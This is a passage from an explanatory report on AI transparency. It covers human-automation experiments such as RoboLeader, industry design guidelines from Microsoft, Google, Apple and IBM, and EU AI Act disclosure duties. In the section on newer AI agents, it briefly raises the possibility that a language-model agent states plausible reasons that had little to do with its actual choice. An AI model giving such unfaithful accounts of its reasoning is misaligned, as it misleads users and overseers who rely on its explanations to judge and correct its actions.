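- The status group saw four icons for the robot's perception, battery, mechanical condition and communications, coloured green, yellow or red.
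- The zone group also saw red and green areas on the map, which marked dangers and advantages from shelling, radio conditions and terrain.
- The projection group also saw what condition the robot would be in at the end of the route, and zones whose opacity showed whether the information was certain.

The students answered questions about the robot during six scenarios. On the four questions used to compare the groups, the status and zone groups averaged 78% and the projection group averaged 76%. A statistical test of the four questions together found a difference between the groups, but follow-up tests found none on any single question. The zone group's trust score rose from 57.2 to 60.7 during the experiment while the other groups' scores fell slightly, though no two groups differed reliably. Workload was about the same in all three groups.

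Some other questions produced much larger gaps. The status group scored 31% when asked why the robot's resources had dropped, compared with 86% for the zone group and 79% for the projection group. But the status group's screen did not show the hazards, so this gap shows little more than that people can read information displayed to them. Boyce and colleagues therefore left such questions out of the comparison between all three groups.

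When the researchers asked what had been useful, 11 of the 15 students in the zone group named the zones. Only three in the projection group did, while 12 named the basic status icons and none named the predicted status icons or the uncertainty markings. The extra information may have led students to ignore even the part that others had found helpful. Boyce and colleagues consider the study only a pilot because it was so small. The task was also passive, with nothing for students to accept or reject, so the experiment could measure what they knew and how much they trusted the robot, but not how much they relied on it.

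Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) later tested a similar robot, this time with participants who also had to look out for threats. Each participant used four versions of the display. According to the 2018 paper, participants understood the robot's reasoning and predicted its next state better when the display showed all three SAT levels than when it showed only the plan and the reasoning. They also trusted the robot more, and their workload did not change. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit.

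Comprehension improved when the researchers added projections, even though the information about reasoning stayed the same, which fits the SAT model poorly. Operators may find it easier to understand why a robot is taking a detour after seeing how much time the detour should save. If so, the levels of information on the screen do not correspond neatly to the operator's levels of situation awareness.

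*Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports two studies in which trust increased with transparency but stopped increasing once the display included uncertainty. This is no reason to leave uncertainty out. Uncertainty gives the operator a reason to be cautious, so it would be more worrying if trust kept rising.

### RoboLeader and complacency

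*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest evidence that an extra fact can do harm. It reports two experiments on complacency, measured by how often people accepted an agent's wrong suggestions. In each experiment, 60 participants guided a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city while watching camera feeds for threats and answering messages from a commander. An agent called RoboLeader suggested a change of route 18 times over three missions, and six of these suggestions were wrong. The commander's messages contained the information participants needed to catch the errors, such as news that a hazard had cleared.

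RoboLeader gave one group of 20 participants only the suggestion. A second group also saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead. A third group saw the reason and how long ago RoboLeader had received the information, for example one hour. In the first experiment, participants had no information about the alternative route. In the second, the map showed possible hazards on both routes, and the reasons were longer because they covered all these hazards and how RoboLeader had weighed them.

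| Average per participant | Suggestion only | With reason | With reason and age of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Correct decisions (of 18) | 14.10 | 15.70 | 14.70 |
| Trust score (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |
| **Experiment 2** | | | |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
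| Correct decisions (of 18) | 13.20 | 13.30 | 13.40 |

In the first experiment, giving participants the reason for RoboLeader's suggestions cut overreliance from 54% to 19%. Without the reason, six participants accepted every wrong suggestion. Underreliance barely changed, at 9% with the reason and 7% without it. The reason probably helped by showing participants what to check. Someone who reads that a suggestion is meant to avoid fog can look for a message about fog.

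Adding the age of the information undid most of this benefit, and overreliance rose to 44%. Wright and colleagues think the age was ambiguous, because participants had no good way to tell whether hour-old news of fog was still accurate. The researchers had also expected too much information to overload people, but the workload scores don't support that explanation well. Participants who saw the age of the information reported less time pressure and less frustration than those who saw only the reason. They seem more likely to have stopped checking than to have struggled to keep up.

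A designer who tested the three versions of RoboLeader with a questionnaire alone would have chosen one of the worse ones. The participants who relied on RoboLeader most appropriately trusted it least and found it less usable, while those with the highest trust scores accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions.

In the second experiment, the reasons made no reliable difference. Participants who saw only the suggestion accepted just one wrong suggestion in six on average, probably because the map let them judge both routes. But they also made fewer correct decisions overall than their counterparts in the first experiment. Judging by the scores, they rejected nearly four of the 12 right suggestions, compared with fewer than one in the first experiment. Information about the surroundings may therefore have replaced much of the overreliance with underreliance, though this evidence is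 only suggestive because the two experiments used different participants.

In the second experiment, people who scored higher on a questionnaire about complacency with automation also made worse route decisions. A display that works for one operator may therefore not work for another. Both experiments made the task easier than it would be with a real convoy, because the simulation paused once participants acknowledged a suggestion and stayed paused until they decided.

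### Navigators and nuclear operators

Most participants in this research have no experience of the job they simulate. Van de Merwe and colleagues found that 12 of the 17 studies they reviewed used students or members of the public, and only four used people with relevant expertise.

One later exception tested a system much like the one on the invented ship. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The experiment was part of a doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*. Beforehand, the researchers observed and interviewed 11 navigators to learn what they need to know when avoiding a collision, and developed the display in workshops with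 five. Transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but not workload, and the thesis concludes that it is an important condition for safe supervision. The evidence is valuable because the participants knew the work. But interpreting a display is easier than taking over a ship in traffic, so the experiment is weaker evidence of whether navigators would step in at the right moment.

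In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson report three experiments on nuclear plant control with licensed operators. In the first two, the automation controlled individual components, and the displays showed its activity beside those components. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, operators responded faster to problems, detected more of them and found the task less complex. In the third experiment, an agent took over whole procedures and had dedicated displays. The benefits disappeared, and operators detected fewer deviations and checked the system's information less often.

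The third experiment changed both the kind of automation and where the information appeared, and either change might explain the result. Separate displays could have drawn operators' attention away from the plant, which would fit Andrada and colleagues' view that looking into a system competes with acting through it. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise designers to consider building transparency information into the displays operators already use.

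### Why the reviews disagree

Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 studies that met their criteria among 1,714 search results. They see a promising effect of transparency on situation awareness and performance, without added workload, when people respond to an agent's proposals or supervise it and can step in. The evidence is weaker when people only monitor the agent. Only two of the studies found that transparency increased workload.

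*Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (Sargent, Walters and Wickens, 2023) is also broadly favourable to transparency. A meta-analysis combines the numerical results of several studies into one estimate. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, an experiment with unmanned vehicles, cites it and two other reviews as evidence that transparency can be associated with more accurate use of automation without increasing decision time or workload.

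In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. The summary of a talk for TorCHI, a Toronto group for human-computer interaction, goes further, describing little evidence that transparency is a generalisable principle and contradictory results even in similar contexts. Rajabiyazdi also ran an experiment in which 24 people used a machine learning system to plan maintenance, and found no evidence that showing a rationale improved how they used it.

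These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because studies can fail to show an average benefit even when one exists, especially if their results vary widely. In an invented example, ten studies find an average effect of 0.3 (the difference between two conditions divided by the spread of scores). Each study's estimate has a standard error of 0.3, and the true effect varies across studies with a standard deviation of 0.5.

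- An analyst who assumes that all ten studies measured a single true effect gets a standard error of 0.3/√10, or about 0.09. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.11 to 0.49, so transparency appears to help.
- An analyst who allows the true effect to vary gets a standard error of √((0.3² + 0.5²)/10), or about 0.18. The interval runs from −0.06 to 0.66, so the average effect could be zero.

Rajabiyazdi drew a conclusion about "the universe of comparable studies", which calls for the wider interval. A narrative review can note which studies found a benefit without drawing such a conclusion, but a designer needs at least a rough one because the next product will not be identical to any in the experiments.

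The measured effect of transparency also depends on which outcome is measured. Explaining an agent's advice should help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, but it may not help with other parts of the task, such as spotting targets on a camera feed. In Wright and colleagues' first experiment, the agent's reasons greatly reduced the number of wrong suggestions that people accepted but had no reliable effect on how many targets they found.

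Small samples add more noise. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, an experiment on letting operators choose how much they see, calculated that it needed 73 participants, each using every display, to reliably detect an effect of 0.43, a figure taken from the same researchers' earlier studies. A comparison between two separate groups of 15, as in the study by Boyce and colleagues, would detect an effect of that size only about one time in five. Many apparent contradictions between small studies could therefore be due to chance.

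Perhaps the largest source of disagreement is that researchers use "transparency" for very different additions to a screen, such as a reason for a suggestion, a map of hazards, a forecast of battery life or a whole new display. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tried to separate two of these in a task with unmanned vehicles, varying whether the system recommended a vehicle and how much additional information it gave. Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. The researchers expected the additional information to help most without a recommendation, but it improved decisions only when there was one. This is consistent with the first RoboLeader experiment, in which a reason was useful because it gave people something to check a suggestion against.

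The title of *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* gives a further reason not to treat all kinds of information as interchangeable. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that transparency usually improves the accuracy of use, but that in some research it made people less accurate by biasing them towards agreeing with the automation.

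The best-supported claim is therefore that, when an agent recommends an action, a short reason the operator can check against other information often helps them accept good recommendations and reject bad ones. There is much less evidence that further detail helps or that transparency makes passive monitoring safer.

### From simulated agents to newer AI agents

Research on operators is still mostly about vehicles, plants and forecasts. In *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, Short (2026) ran two experiments with 208 and 163 participants, far more than in most earlier studies. As the title indicates, people's use of the automation depended on its reliability, the kinds of errors it made and its transparency. A display tested with an agent that is right two thirds of the time, like RoboLeader, may work differently with one that is almost always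 right, because the operator would have few errors to learn from.

The SAT levels apply readily to an AI agent that writes software or books travel. The agent could show its user the steps it plans to take, its reasons for them and what it expects to change. But the operator experiments relied on the stated reasons being the real ones, which these users cannot take for granted. RoboLeader's messages came from a script, so when a message gave fog as the reason for a detour, fog was the reason. An agent built on a language model can give a plausible reason that had little to do with its choice. Its user would then have to check whether the stated reason is the real one as well as whether it is a good one, and these experiments did not test how well people can do that.

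## How industry guidelines turn transparency into design rules

Designers of music apps or chatbots are more likely to consult guidelines than to test a product in a simulator before release, which few of them can do. Microsoft, Google, Apple and IBM have all published guidelines. Each company had to turn the broad idea that people should understand a system into instructions a designer can apply to a screen.

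### Forerunners

Much of the advice in industry guidelines is older than the products it applies to. According to Amershi and colleagues, Donald Norman (1994) and Kristina Höök (2000) recommended managing people's expectations of software agents and adding safeguards, such as a step that verifies an action. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) covers software that sometimes acts by itself and sometimes waits for the user. Eight of Microsoft's 18 guidelines correspond to principles in that paper.

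Horvitz also proposed a method for deciding when such software should act. It compares the expected costs and benefits of acting with those of waiting, given how likely it is that the user wants the action. In an invented example, an email program infers that the user may want to put a meeting in the calendar. A correct entry saves one minute, an unwanted entry takes four minutes to sort out, and answering a question about it takes 0.2 minutes. If p is the probability that the user wants the entry, the expected gains in minutes are:

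- 0 if the program does nothing
- p − 0.2 if it asks
- p − 4(1 − p), or 5p − 4, if it acts without asking

The program should ask when p is between 0.2 and 0.95, and act without asking when p is higher. If an unwanted entry took only half a minute to sort out, the threshold for acting without asking would drop to 0.6. How often the program should interrupt therefore depends on how long a mistake takes to fix, as well as on how often the program makes one.

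### How Microsoft got from 168 suggestions to 18 rules

Amershi and colleagues collected 168 candidate guidelines from academic papers, public articles and industry sources, including customer feedback on Microsoft's own products. Three team members grouped the candidates into 35 concepts. They then reduced these to 20 by removing concepts that were too vague ("build trust"), too specific to one kind of AI ("establish that the bot is not human") or not specific to AI ("display output effectively").

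Dropping "build trust" was sensible because it gives designers a goal but no way to reach it. Dropping the rule about bots was a greater loss. The Aer Lingus bot, which did not identify itself, would have violated that rule, and the rule no longer looks like a special case now that so many products include a chatbot.

Eleven members of the team then inspected 13 products for examples of the 20 guidelines. They merged some guidelines that overlapped and removed others, such as "explore vs. exploit in moderation", because nobody could find an example in an interface. They rewrote the rest in the short, conjunction-free form described earlier and split those that didn't fit it, which brought the total to 18.

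Five of the 18 are especially relevant to transparency. The examples come from practitioners who later tested the guidelines on real products.

| Rule | Wording | Followed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Make clear what the system can do | An activity tracker lists everything it measures | A voice assistant gives no hint of the commands it accepts |
| G2 | Make clear how well the system can do what it can do | A music app introduces songs with "we think you'll like" | A navigation app gives no sign of how accurate its arrival times are |
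| G11 | Make clear why the system did what it did | A navigation app labels its route as the fastest | Another calls its route the "best" without giving the criteria |
| G16 | Convey the consequences of user actions | A music app confirms that a "like" will bring similar songs | A social network leaves it unclear what unfollowing someone will change |
| G18 | Notify users about changes | A navigation app points out new features in small callouts | A social network updates its ranking algorithm without notice |

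G1 and G2 call for telling users about the system in general, and G11 calls for explaining a particular output. G16 and G18 help users keep their mental models up to date as a product adapts.

G2 comes with a clarification that users should understand "how often the AI system may make mistakes", which seems to call for an error rate. The practitioner who tested the music app still rated "we think you'll like" as a clear application of the rule, although the phrase implies only that a recommendation may be wrong. Another practitioner gave an email product credit under G2 because its help text called a feature "magic", which suggested that its makers could not fully explain it. Google's guidebook advises against promising magic, so an evaluator who had read both sets of guidelines might well have marked the same text as a violation.

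### What 49 practitioners found

For the main test, Amershi and colleagues recruited 49 people through mailing lists at a large software company. All had at least a year's experience working in or studying human-computer interaction. Each took one feature of a familiar product and looked for places where it followed or broke the guidelines, a task designed to take about an hour. The 20 products covered ten categories, including email, navigation and online shopping.

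After the researchers removed duplicates and corrected misunderstandings, 785 examples remained. Participants judged 313 (40%) to be applications of a guideline and 277 (35%) to be violations. They rated 89 as neutral and said the guideline did not apply in the other 106. They found examples of nearly every guideline in every category, but none in social networks for G10, which covers what to do when the system is in doubt.

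Participants often found G2 and G11 relevant but violated. G11 had among the most violations and among the fewest "does not apply" responses, so participants could imagine a useful explanation in most products but often could not get one. Some explanations left out what participants wanted to know. For example, one email product listed the factors that made a message important, but a participant asked whether they all counted equally. Amershi and colleagues add that companies may have reasons to withhold explanations. A search engine that explained its rankings would make it easier for website owners to manipulate them.

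Participants confused G1 (at that stage, "Make capabilities clear") with G2 ("Set expectations of quality") five times and with G11 ("Make explanations of behavior available") eight times. Amershi and colleagues rewrote the guidelines in parallel wording and showed them to 11 experts. Ten said G1 and G2 had different meanings, but five still found them hard to tell apart. For example, a photo app might state that it recognises friends who face the camera, which describes both what it can do and how well. The distinction is still worth keeping, because a company could satisfy G1 with a long list of features and never mention that half of them work badly.

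The test is good evidence that practitioners can understand most of the guidelines and apply them to many kinds of products. But the team had already removed rules it could find no examples for, so the broad relevance of the remaining ones is less surprising. The numbers of applications and violations also can't be read as a pass rate, because participants were looking for both and earned more money for each example they documented with a screenshot.

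The evaluation provides much less evidence about users. Nobody measured whether people better understood the products that followed G11, or rejected more of those products' wrong outputs. Two displays in the first RoboLeader experiment gave a reason, and an evaluator would probably have judged that both followed G11, although overreliance was far higher with one than with the other.

### Google's advice on explanations

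Microsoft's guideline G11 recommends giving users an explanation. Google PAIR's *Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of the *People + AI Guidebook*, helps designers decide what an explanation should include and when to omit it. Many of its examples come from two imaginary apps, one that recommends running routes and one that identifies plants.

The first aim in the chapter is trust calibration. Google PAIR accepts that telling users a prediction could be wrong may lower their trust in that prediction, but suggests that they may rely on the product more in the long term because it disappoints them less often. This is plausible, but the chapter includes no results that support it. The guidebook draws on dozens of Google's own user studies, whose details are proprietary.

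Telling users what data a system has can help them notice when they have information it lacks. After 6pm, the running app should warn that its recommendations don't account for street lighting. Google PAIR contrasts this warning with "Be careful on your evening run", which gives the runner nothing to check. The lighting warning works much like the invented cue on hard cases described earlier, because it appears when the missing data matter and the runner can easily find out whether a street is lit.

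Google PAIR also asks designers to explain which personal data they collect and why, whether the system uses one person's data or everyone's, and whether the user can delete them. For example, a navigation app might tell someone to leave in five minutes for an appointment. A user who has forgotten sharing their calendar with the app may become suspicious, or may wrongly assume that it has access to their whole schedule. Google PAIR therefore recommends stating the source of the information in the notification.

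Google PAIR also recommends explaining a system's behavior right after the user acts, when cause and effect are easiest to connect. For example, someone in New York's Little Italy asks an app for restaurants and sees only Italian ones, which they rarely visit. They may conclude that the app doesn't account for their taste, unless it shows that it only searches within one block.

The amount of explanation should depend on the stakes. Commuters may not need to know how an app estimates their arrival time, but a traveller who enters an airport as the destination should be told that the traffic data refresh only once an hour. A runner recovering from an injury should see that the app chose a route for its even surface and gentle slopes.

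For most products, Google PAIR prefers partial explanations, which cover what affects the user's trust and decisions and leave out what is unknown, too complex or not useful. It divides them into two kinds, which roughly match Walmsley's type and token transparency:

- General system explanations describe how the whole system behaves. The plant app might state that it uses colour and leaf shape, or that 75% of its training examples were plants native to North America and 25% came from South America.
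- Specific output explanations give the reason for one result, such as that a leaf is not a maple because it does not have five points.

Users can also learn from comparisons and experiments. The plant app could show the pictures of poison oak most similar to the hiker's photo beside similar pictures of other leaves. A hiker who suspects that the app gave too much weight to a leaf's colour could photograph the plant again in more even light and see whether the answer changes.

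Google PAIR makes exceptions at both extremes. A phone camera that adjusts to the light needs no explanation, because describing the adjustment would distract the photographer. This is a case for transparency-in-use, although the chapter does not use the term. Google PAIR thinks people could reasonably expect complete disclosure for government software used to sentence criminals, with enough detail for a third party to replicate the results, which is far more than COMPAS discloses.

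The chapter is weaker on checking whether an explanation has worked. Its sample questions for user research cover how much people trust a recommendation, what would increase their trust and whether they are satisfied with the explanation. None of them tests whether people can recognise a wrong recommendation, so a plant app could do well on all of them even if some users ate poisonous berries that it had identified as safe.

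### Attributions and limits at Apple

Apple's guidance for machine learning includes a narrower form of partial explanation, called an attribution, which gives the basis for a result without explaining exactly how the model works. A bookshop app might recommend a thriller with the words "Because you've read mysteries". This tells the reader enough to ignore the suggestion if the mysteries were a present for someone else, and it takes up only one line on the screen. But Apple also asks designers to consider how they want attributions to affect people, and a designer who starts with that question may choose the most persuasive reason over the most informative one.

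Apple presents attributions as one of several ways to deal with mistakes. They can help people understand an error, and stating the system's limitations prepares people for one. According to WWDC Notes' *Designing Great ML Experiences*, a community summary of a 2019 Apple talk, designers should explain a limitation when the user runs into it. For example, Memoji, which animates a cartoon face to match the user's own, alerts people when the light is too low or their face is too far away. People then learn what to change when they need to, and don't have to remember a list of limits from the welcome screen.

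Some features have no obvious place for such a notice. Apple's *Defining the role of machine learning in your app* notes that people may not know a feature exists if they cannot see it, which makes it harder to tell them how reliable it is and to get their feedback. An evaluator who inspects only the visible interface could also miss the feature.

### Whether to show confidence

A confidence display is a number, word or graphic that shows a system's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct. Google PAIR describes several forms, including categories such as "best match" and "match unsure", a short list of the most likely answers, percentages, and graphics such as error bars. It advises designers to set aside plenty of time for testing, and to leave confidence out if it does not affect users' decisions. Few people would know what to do differently at 87% than at 85.8%. Percentages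 can also look odd, such as a 97% match for a song the user has played many times.

A confidence score for only the most likely answer is a poor guide to action when a less likely answer is much more dangerous. For example, a plant app might give a leaf an 80% chance of being maple and a 15% chance of being poison oak. A hiker who sees only "Maple (80%)" may reasonably pick it up, but one who sees both possibilities has good reason to leave it alone, because a 15% chance of a painful rash outweighs the pleasure of holding a maple leaf.

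The confidence value shown to users may also be wrong. Apple tells developers to check that confidence values correspond to the quality of results, since higher confidence does not always mean a better result. One of Google PAIR's sample explanations, "This app categorizes images with 80% confidence on average", needs this check. Users will probably take it to mean that the app is right 80% of the time, but a model can average 80% confidence and be right in only 60% of cases.

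Apple treats confidence partly as information to help the designer decide how to present a result. WWDC Notes gives the example of predicting when a user will get home. A range of times is better than an 85% chance of arriving at 6pm, because the user can use the range to decide when to put dinner in the oven. If confidence is low, the app can ask the user for help, for instance to confirm that a photo shows the person it has identified.

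Smaller organisations have issued their own rules, some of them less cautious. In its *Core guidelines*, part of a company design system, Watermark tells designers to label the output of predictive AI with a confidence indicator. Projects by IF, in a catalogue of design patterns, accepts that confidence displays can remind people that AI is fallible, but warns that they may create false certainty and shift responsibility onto users. With the plant app, for example, the company could shift responsibility for an accident by pointing out that the screen showed 80%, even though the hiker was never told how to handle the remaining 20% uncertainty.

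### IBM's principles for generative AI

Most of the early guidelines assume a system that sorts, ranks or predicts. Weisz, He and colleagues (2024), in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications*, argue that software that produces text, images or code needs different advice. Such software can give a different result each time the user presses the same button, which they call generative variability. This makes the old principle of consistency even harder to follow than personalised search results do. Google's advice to weigh false positives against false negatives also has little meaning when the output is a picture.

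Weisz and colleagues, who work at IBM, have doubts about two of Microsoft's rules. G1, which asks developers to make clear what the system can do, is hard to follow when they do not know everything a large model can do. G11, which asks them to explain why the system did what it did, may matter less to someone who wants a good picture, because they can judge the picture without knowing how the software made it. This argument is convincing for illustrations but much less so for a chatbot's answer to a medical question, because the user often cannot tell from reading the answer whether it is good.

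"Design Principles for Generative AI Applications" proposes six principles, each with four strategies for applying it. Three reinterpret familiar concerns: designing responsibly, designing for mental models, and designing for appropriate trust and reliance. The other three address generative variability, co-creation (letting the user influence what the system makes), and imperfection.

In the guidelines, "imperfection" means both flaws in an output, such as a bug in generated code, and a mismatch between what a user wanted, what they typed and how the model interpreted it. The mismatch would remain even if better models eliminated the flaws. For example, a user who asks for "a short summary" may want two lines or two pages, and explaining the model won't show which.

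Early feedback led Weisz and colleagues to treat explainability as one way to achieve appropriate trust and reliance, rather than as an end in itself. Their other strategies include being upfront about the system's limits, identifying the source material behind an output, and adding friction, which means slowing users down at important decisions so that they think critically about an output. Friction deliberately sacrifices some transparency-in-use and conflicts with the spirit of Microsoft's rules on efficiency, although a designer could make a tool easy to start and still have it ask users to check an email before sending it to the whole company.

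To test an earlier draft, 18 practitioners at IBM examined nine commercial products, including ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. They first looked for examples of each principle without seeing the strategies, so that the list would not limit what they noticed. They then uncovered the strategies, matched them to the examples and rated their relevance. Two product teams later used the principles in their own design work. Like Microsoft's test, the exercise tested whether designers could use the advice but did not measure whether users made better decisions.

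The principles are also harder to check than Microsoft's rules. One strategy is to "expose or limit emergent behaviors", which are abilities beyond the product's intended use. A product complies whether it reveals such an ability or blocks it. Microsoft's ban on conjunctions would have ruled out this wording. Weisz and colleagues do not intend their principles as hard rules and let designers decide which apply. This makes the list useful for planning a product but hard to use for evaluating one.

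### Where the companies differ

The table compares the companies' advice on four questions that users might ask.

| User's question | Microsoft | Google | Apple | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can it do? | Make this clear (G1) | Describe abilities and limits early | Explain a limit when the user meets it | Explain abilities and limits upfront |
| How often is it wrong? | Make this clear (G2) | Describe known strengths and weaknesses | Set expectations about accuracy | Warn that outputs may not match expectations |
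| How sure is it of this output? | Offer choices or do less when in doubt (G10) | Show confidence if tests find that it helps | Check that confidence matches quality | Point out uncertainty the system can detect |
| Why did it produce this? | Give access to an explanation (G11) | Explain what affects the decision | Give the basis, not the model's workings | Identify the source material |

Wright, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines*, compared 18 guidelines from Microsoft, 113 from Google and 59 from Apple. They sorted the guidelines by topic and calculated what share of each company's list fell under each topic. The comparison predates IBM's principles. This team, from Georgia Tech and the University of Konstanz, is not the one that ran the RoboLeader experiments.

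Nearly 40% of Microsoft's guidelines concerned expectations and mental models. Google devoted much more of its list to training data and model design, while Apple focused more on confidence, multiple options and preventing errors. Wright and colleagues suggest that these differences reflect how each company worked. Microsoft's researchers drew on academic literature and published their tests, Google's guidebook combined research with experience from product teams, and Apple provided no references or data.

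The percentages are rough. The company totals add up to 190 guidelines and the topic totals to 176, while the text refers to 194. The sorting is also debatable, since "Make clear why the system did what it did" appears under mental models rather than explainability. Counts are also a weak measure of how important a company considers a topic, because dividing the same advice into smaller pieces raises the count.

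Apple and Google use "calibration" for two unrelated problems, which could mislead a designer who searches both companies' guidelines for advice on it. Apple uses the word to mean setting up a feature for a particular person. Six of its guidelines cover this, including one against asking people to do it more than once. Google's use of the word concerns how much users trust the system.

Wright and colleagues also published a merged list of guidelines and invited others to extend it. *Interface*, from AI Open Guidelines, includes the explainability guideline "Avoid being too specific or too general". Two evaluators could easily use it to justify opposite verdicts on the same screen, though few designers would object to it.

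### Applying the rules to AI agents

Design guidance increasingly covers generative AI. By 2025, Apple's Human Interface Guidelines had a separate page on it, which Apple's developer talk *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025) lists as a resource. In *UX Roundup*, Nielsen (2026) recommends showing the context, sources and rules behind AI answers.

An AI agent's context often includes files in which the user has stored instructions and background information. Nielsen Norman Group's *Context Libraries* reports that experienced users of the AI system Claude rarely edit these files and often cannot find them. An agent could therefore follow an instruction that its user wrote months ago and has since forgotten. Google PAIR's advice on data sources would help, because a note naming the files the agent used for an action would let the user see that one was out of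 date.

Other rules need more than a new example to cover agents. Under G16, designers should convey how a user's actions will affect the system's future behaviour, such as which songs it will recommend. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder needs to know what will happen to the files, and that information is closer to the projected outcomes in the SAT model.

Google PAIR advises product teams to increase automation in small steps under the user's guidance. It adds, "Automate more when trust is high, or risk of error is low." The "or" is a mistake if an agent can do serious damage, because high trust may be misplaced. Horvitz's calculation is a better guide because it depends on how likely the action is to be right and how much harm a mistake would do. A user who trusts the calendar program completely still loses four minutes to every unwanted entry.

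### Disclosing that AI helped

Some guidance concerns people who may never use the system, such as readers of an article written with its help. Nielsen Norman Group's *When Should You Disclose AI Use?*, published in September 2026, presents PACED, a framework of five factors to weigh when deciding whether to disclose AI's role in producing text. It defines an AI disclosure as a human-readable statement that explains how AI was involved in creating content, so a watermark that only software can detect does not count.

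Either the creator of the content or someone else can add a disclosure. The American television station KXAN noted under one article that its journalists had gathered the facts, AI had helped convert the article to another format, and staff had edited the result. Google Docs marked part of a document with "This section resembles AI text". Readers learn less from the Google label because it describes only the style of the text, not what AI did or who checked it.

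Nielsen Norman Group found no consistent reaction to statements disclosing AI use. It cites Licenji and Hoxha's review of 47 studies on AI in news. Only ten of the studies isolated the effect of telling readers about AI, and those ten showed no consistent loss of trust or credibility. In an experiment by Purcell and colleagues, strangers sent each other messages and then decided how much real money to entrust to the sender. Labelling a message as AI-assisted did not reduce the amount. However, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, in which people tended to place less trust in those who admitted using AI. Nielsen Norman Group concludes that reactions depend on the audience, the context, and the kind and amount of work AI did.

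This helps a publisher predict how readers will respond, but it does not settle whether readers ought to know that AI was used. If readers trust an article less after learning that AI wrote it, the disclosure may have corrected a false impression. A publisher that disclosed AI use only when it expected no loss of trust would tend to stay silent when readers most want to be told.

Apple strongly encourages Apple News publishers to explain how they used AI when it generated or helped produce an article. They need not mention AI used for research, headlines or editing if a journalist composed the article and vetted all the information, so an article without a disclosure may still have involved AI. The Thumbprint design system requires clear wording such as "Powered by AI" on dynamic content and recommends telling users what data the AI used.

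According to Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data*, Apple's app review rules require developers to disclose that they share personal data with another company's AI, and to get the user's permission first. This is stricter than advice on how to word an attribution, because apps must comply to be approved.

European law has required some disclosures since August 2026. In *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, Friedman (2026) warns designers that the sparkle icons often used to mark AI features are not enough.

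## Official rules and standards on what users must be told

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires the labels that Friedman discusses. Article 50 is meant to ensure that members of the public know when they are talking to AI or looking at something it made. Article 13 is meant to help organisations that use high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, understand those systems.

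Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the system professionally. If a bank buys credit-scoring software, the seller is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

| Duty | Who informs whom | By when | In force | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
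| Article 50(1): you are dealing with AI | Provider informs anyone who interacts with the system | Start of the first interaction | Since 2 August 2026 | Open the product as a new user |
| Article 50(2): AI made or altered this content | Provider informs anyone who tests the content with a detector | When they test it | Since 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for older systems | Run the detector on original and edited outputs |
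| Article 50(3): a system is reading your emotions or sorting you by biometric data | Deployer informs the people exposed to it | First exposure | Since 2 August 2026 | Visit the place or use the service |
| Article 50(4): this is a deepfake, or AI text on a public matter that no editor has reviewed | Deployer informs the audience | First exposure | Since 2 August 2026 | Look for a label, or ask for evidence of review |
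| Article 13: what a high-risk system does, and how well | Provider informs the deployer | When it supplies the system | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Compare the instructions with the Act's list and with test results |

Article 50(1) requires a chatbot's provider to build in the notice that identifies it as a chatbot. A shop that installs another company's chatbot is a deployer, not the provider. Friedman's article puts this duty under Article 50(4), which could mislead a design team about who is responsible.

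The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the high-risk rules and took effect six days before many of them were due to apply. According to the National Law Review, systems used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement now have until December 2027. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records a delay from August 2027 to August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. The amendment, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also lets the Commission limit Article 13 for some of these products if other safety laws protect people at least as well.

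A job applicant can already expect a chatbot that interviews them to identify itself as AI, but the employer cannot yet use Article 13 to demand accuracy figures for the software that ranks applications.

### Telling people that they face AI

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give practical advice on Article 50. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. When the Commission approved the text in July, it said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted.

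The European Commission considers several common notices insufficient on their own, including a sentence in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant", and a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI". "This system uses LLMs" also fails, because it names a technology without telling users that they are dealing with a machine. "You are interacting with an AI system" beside the text box would be enough. On the telephone, the system should say in words that it is an AI system, because a distinctive tone is not sufficient.

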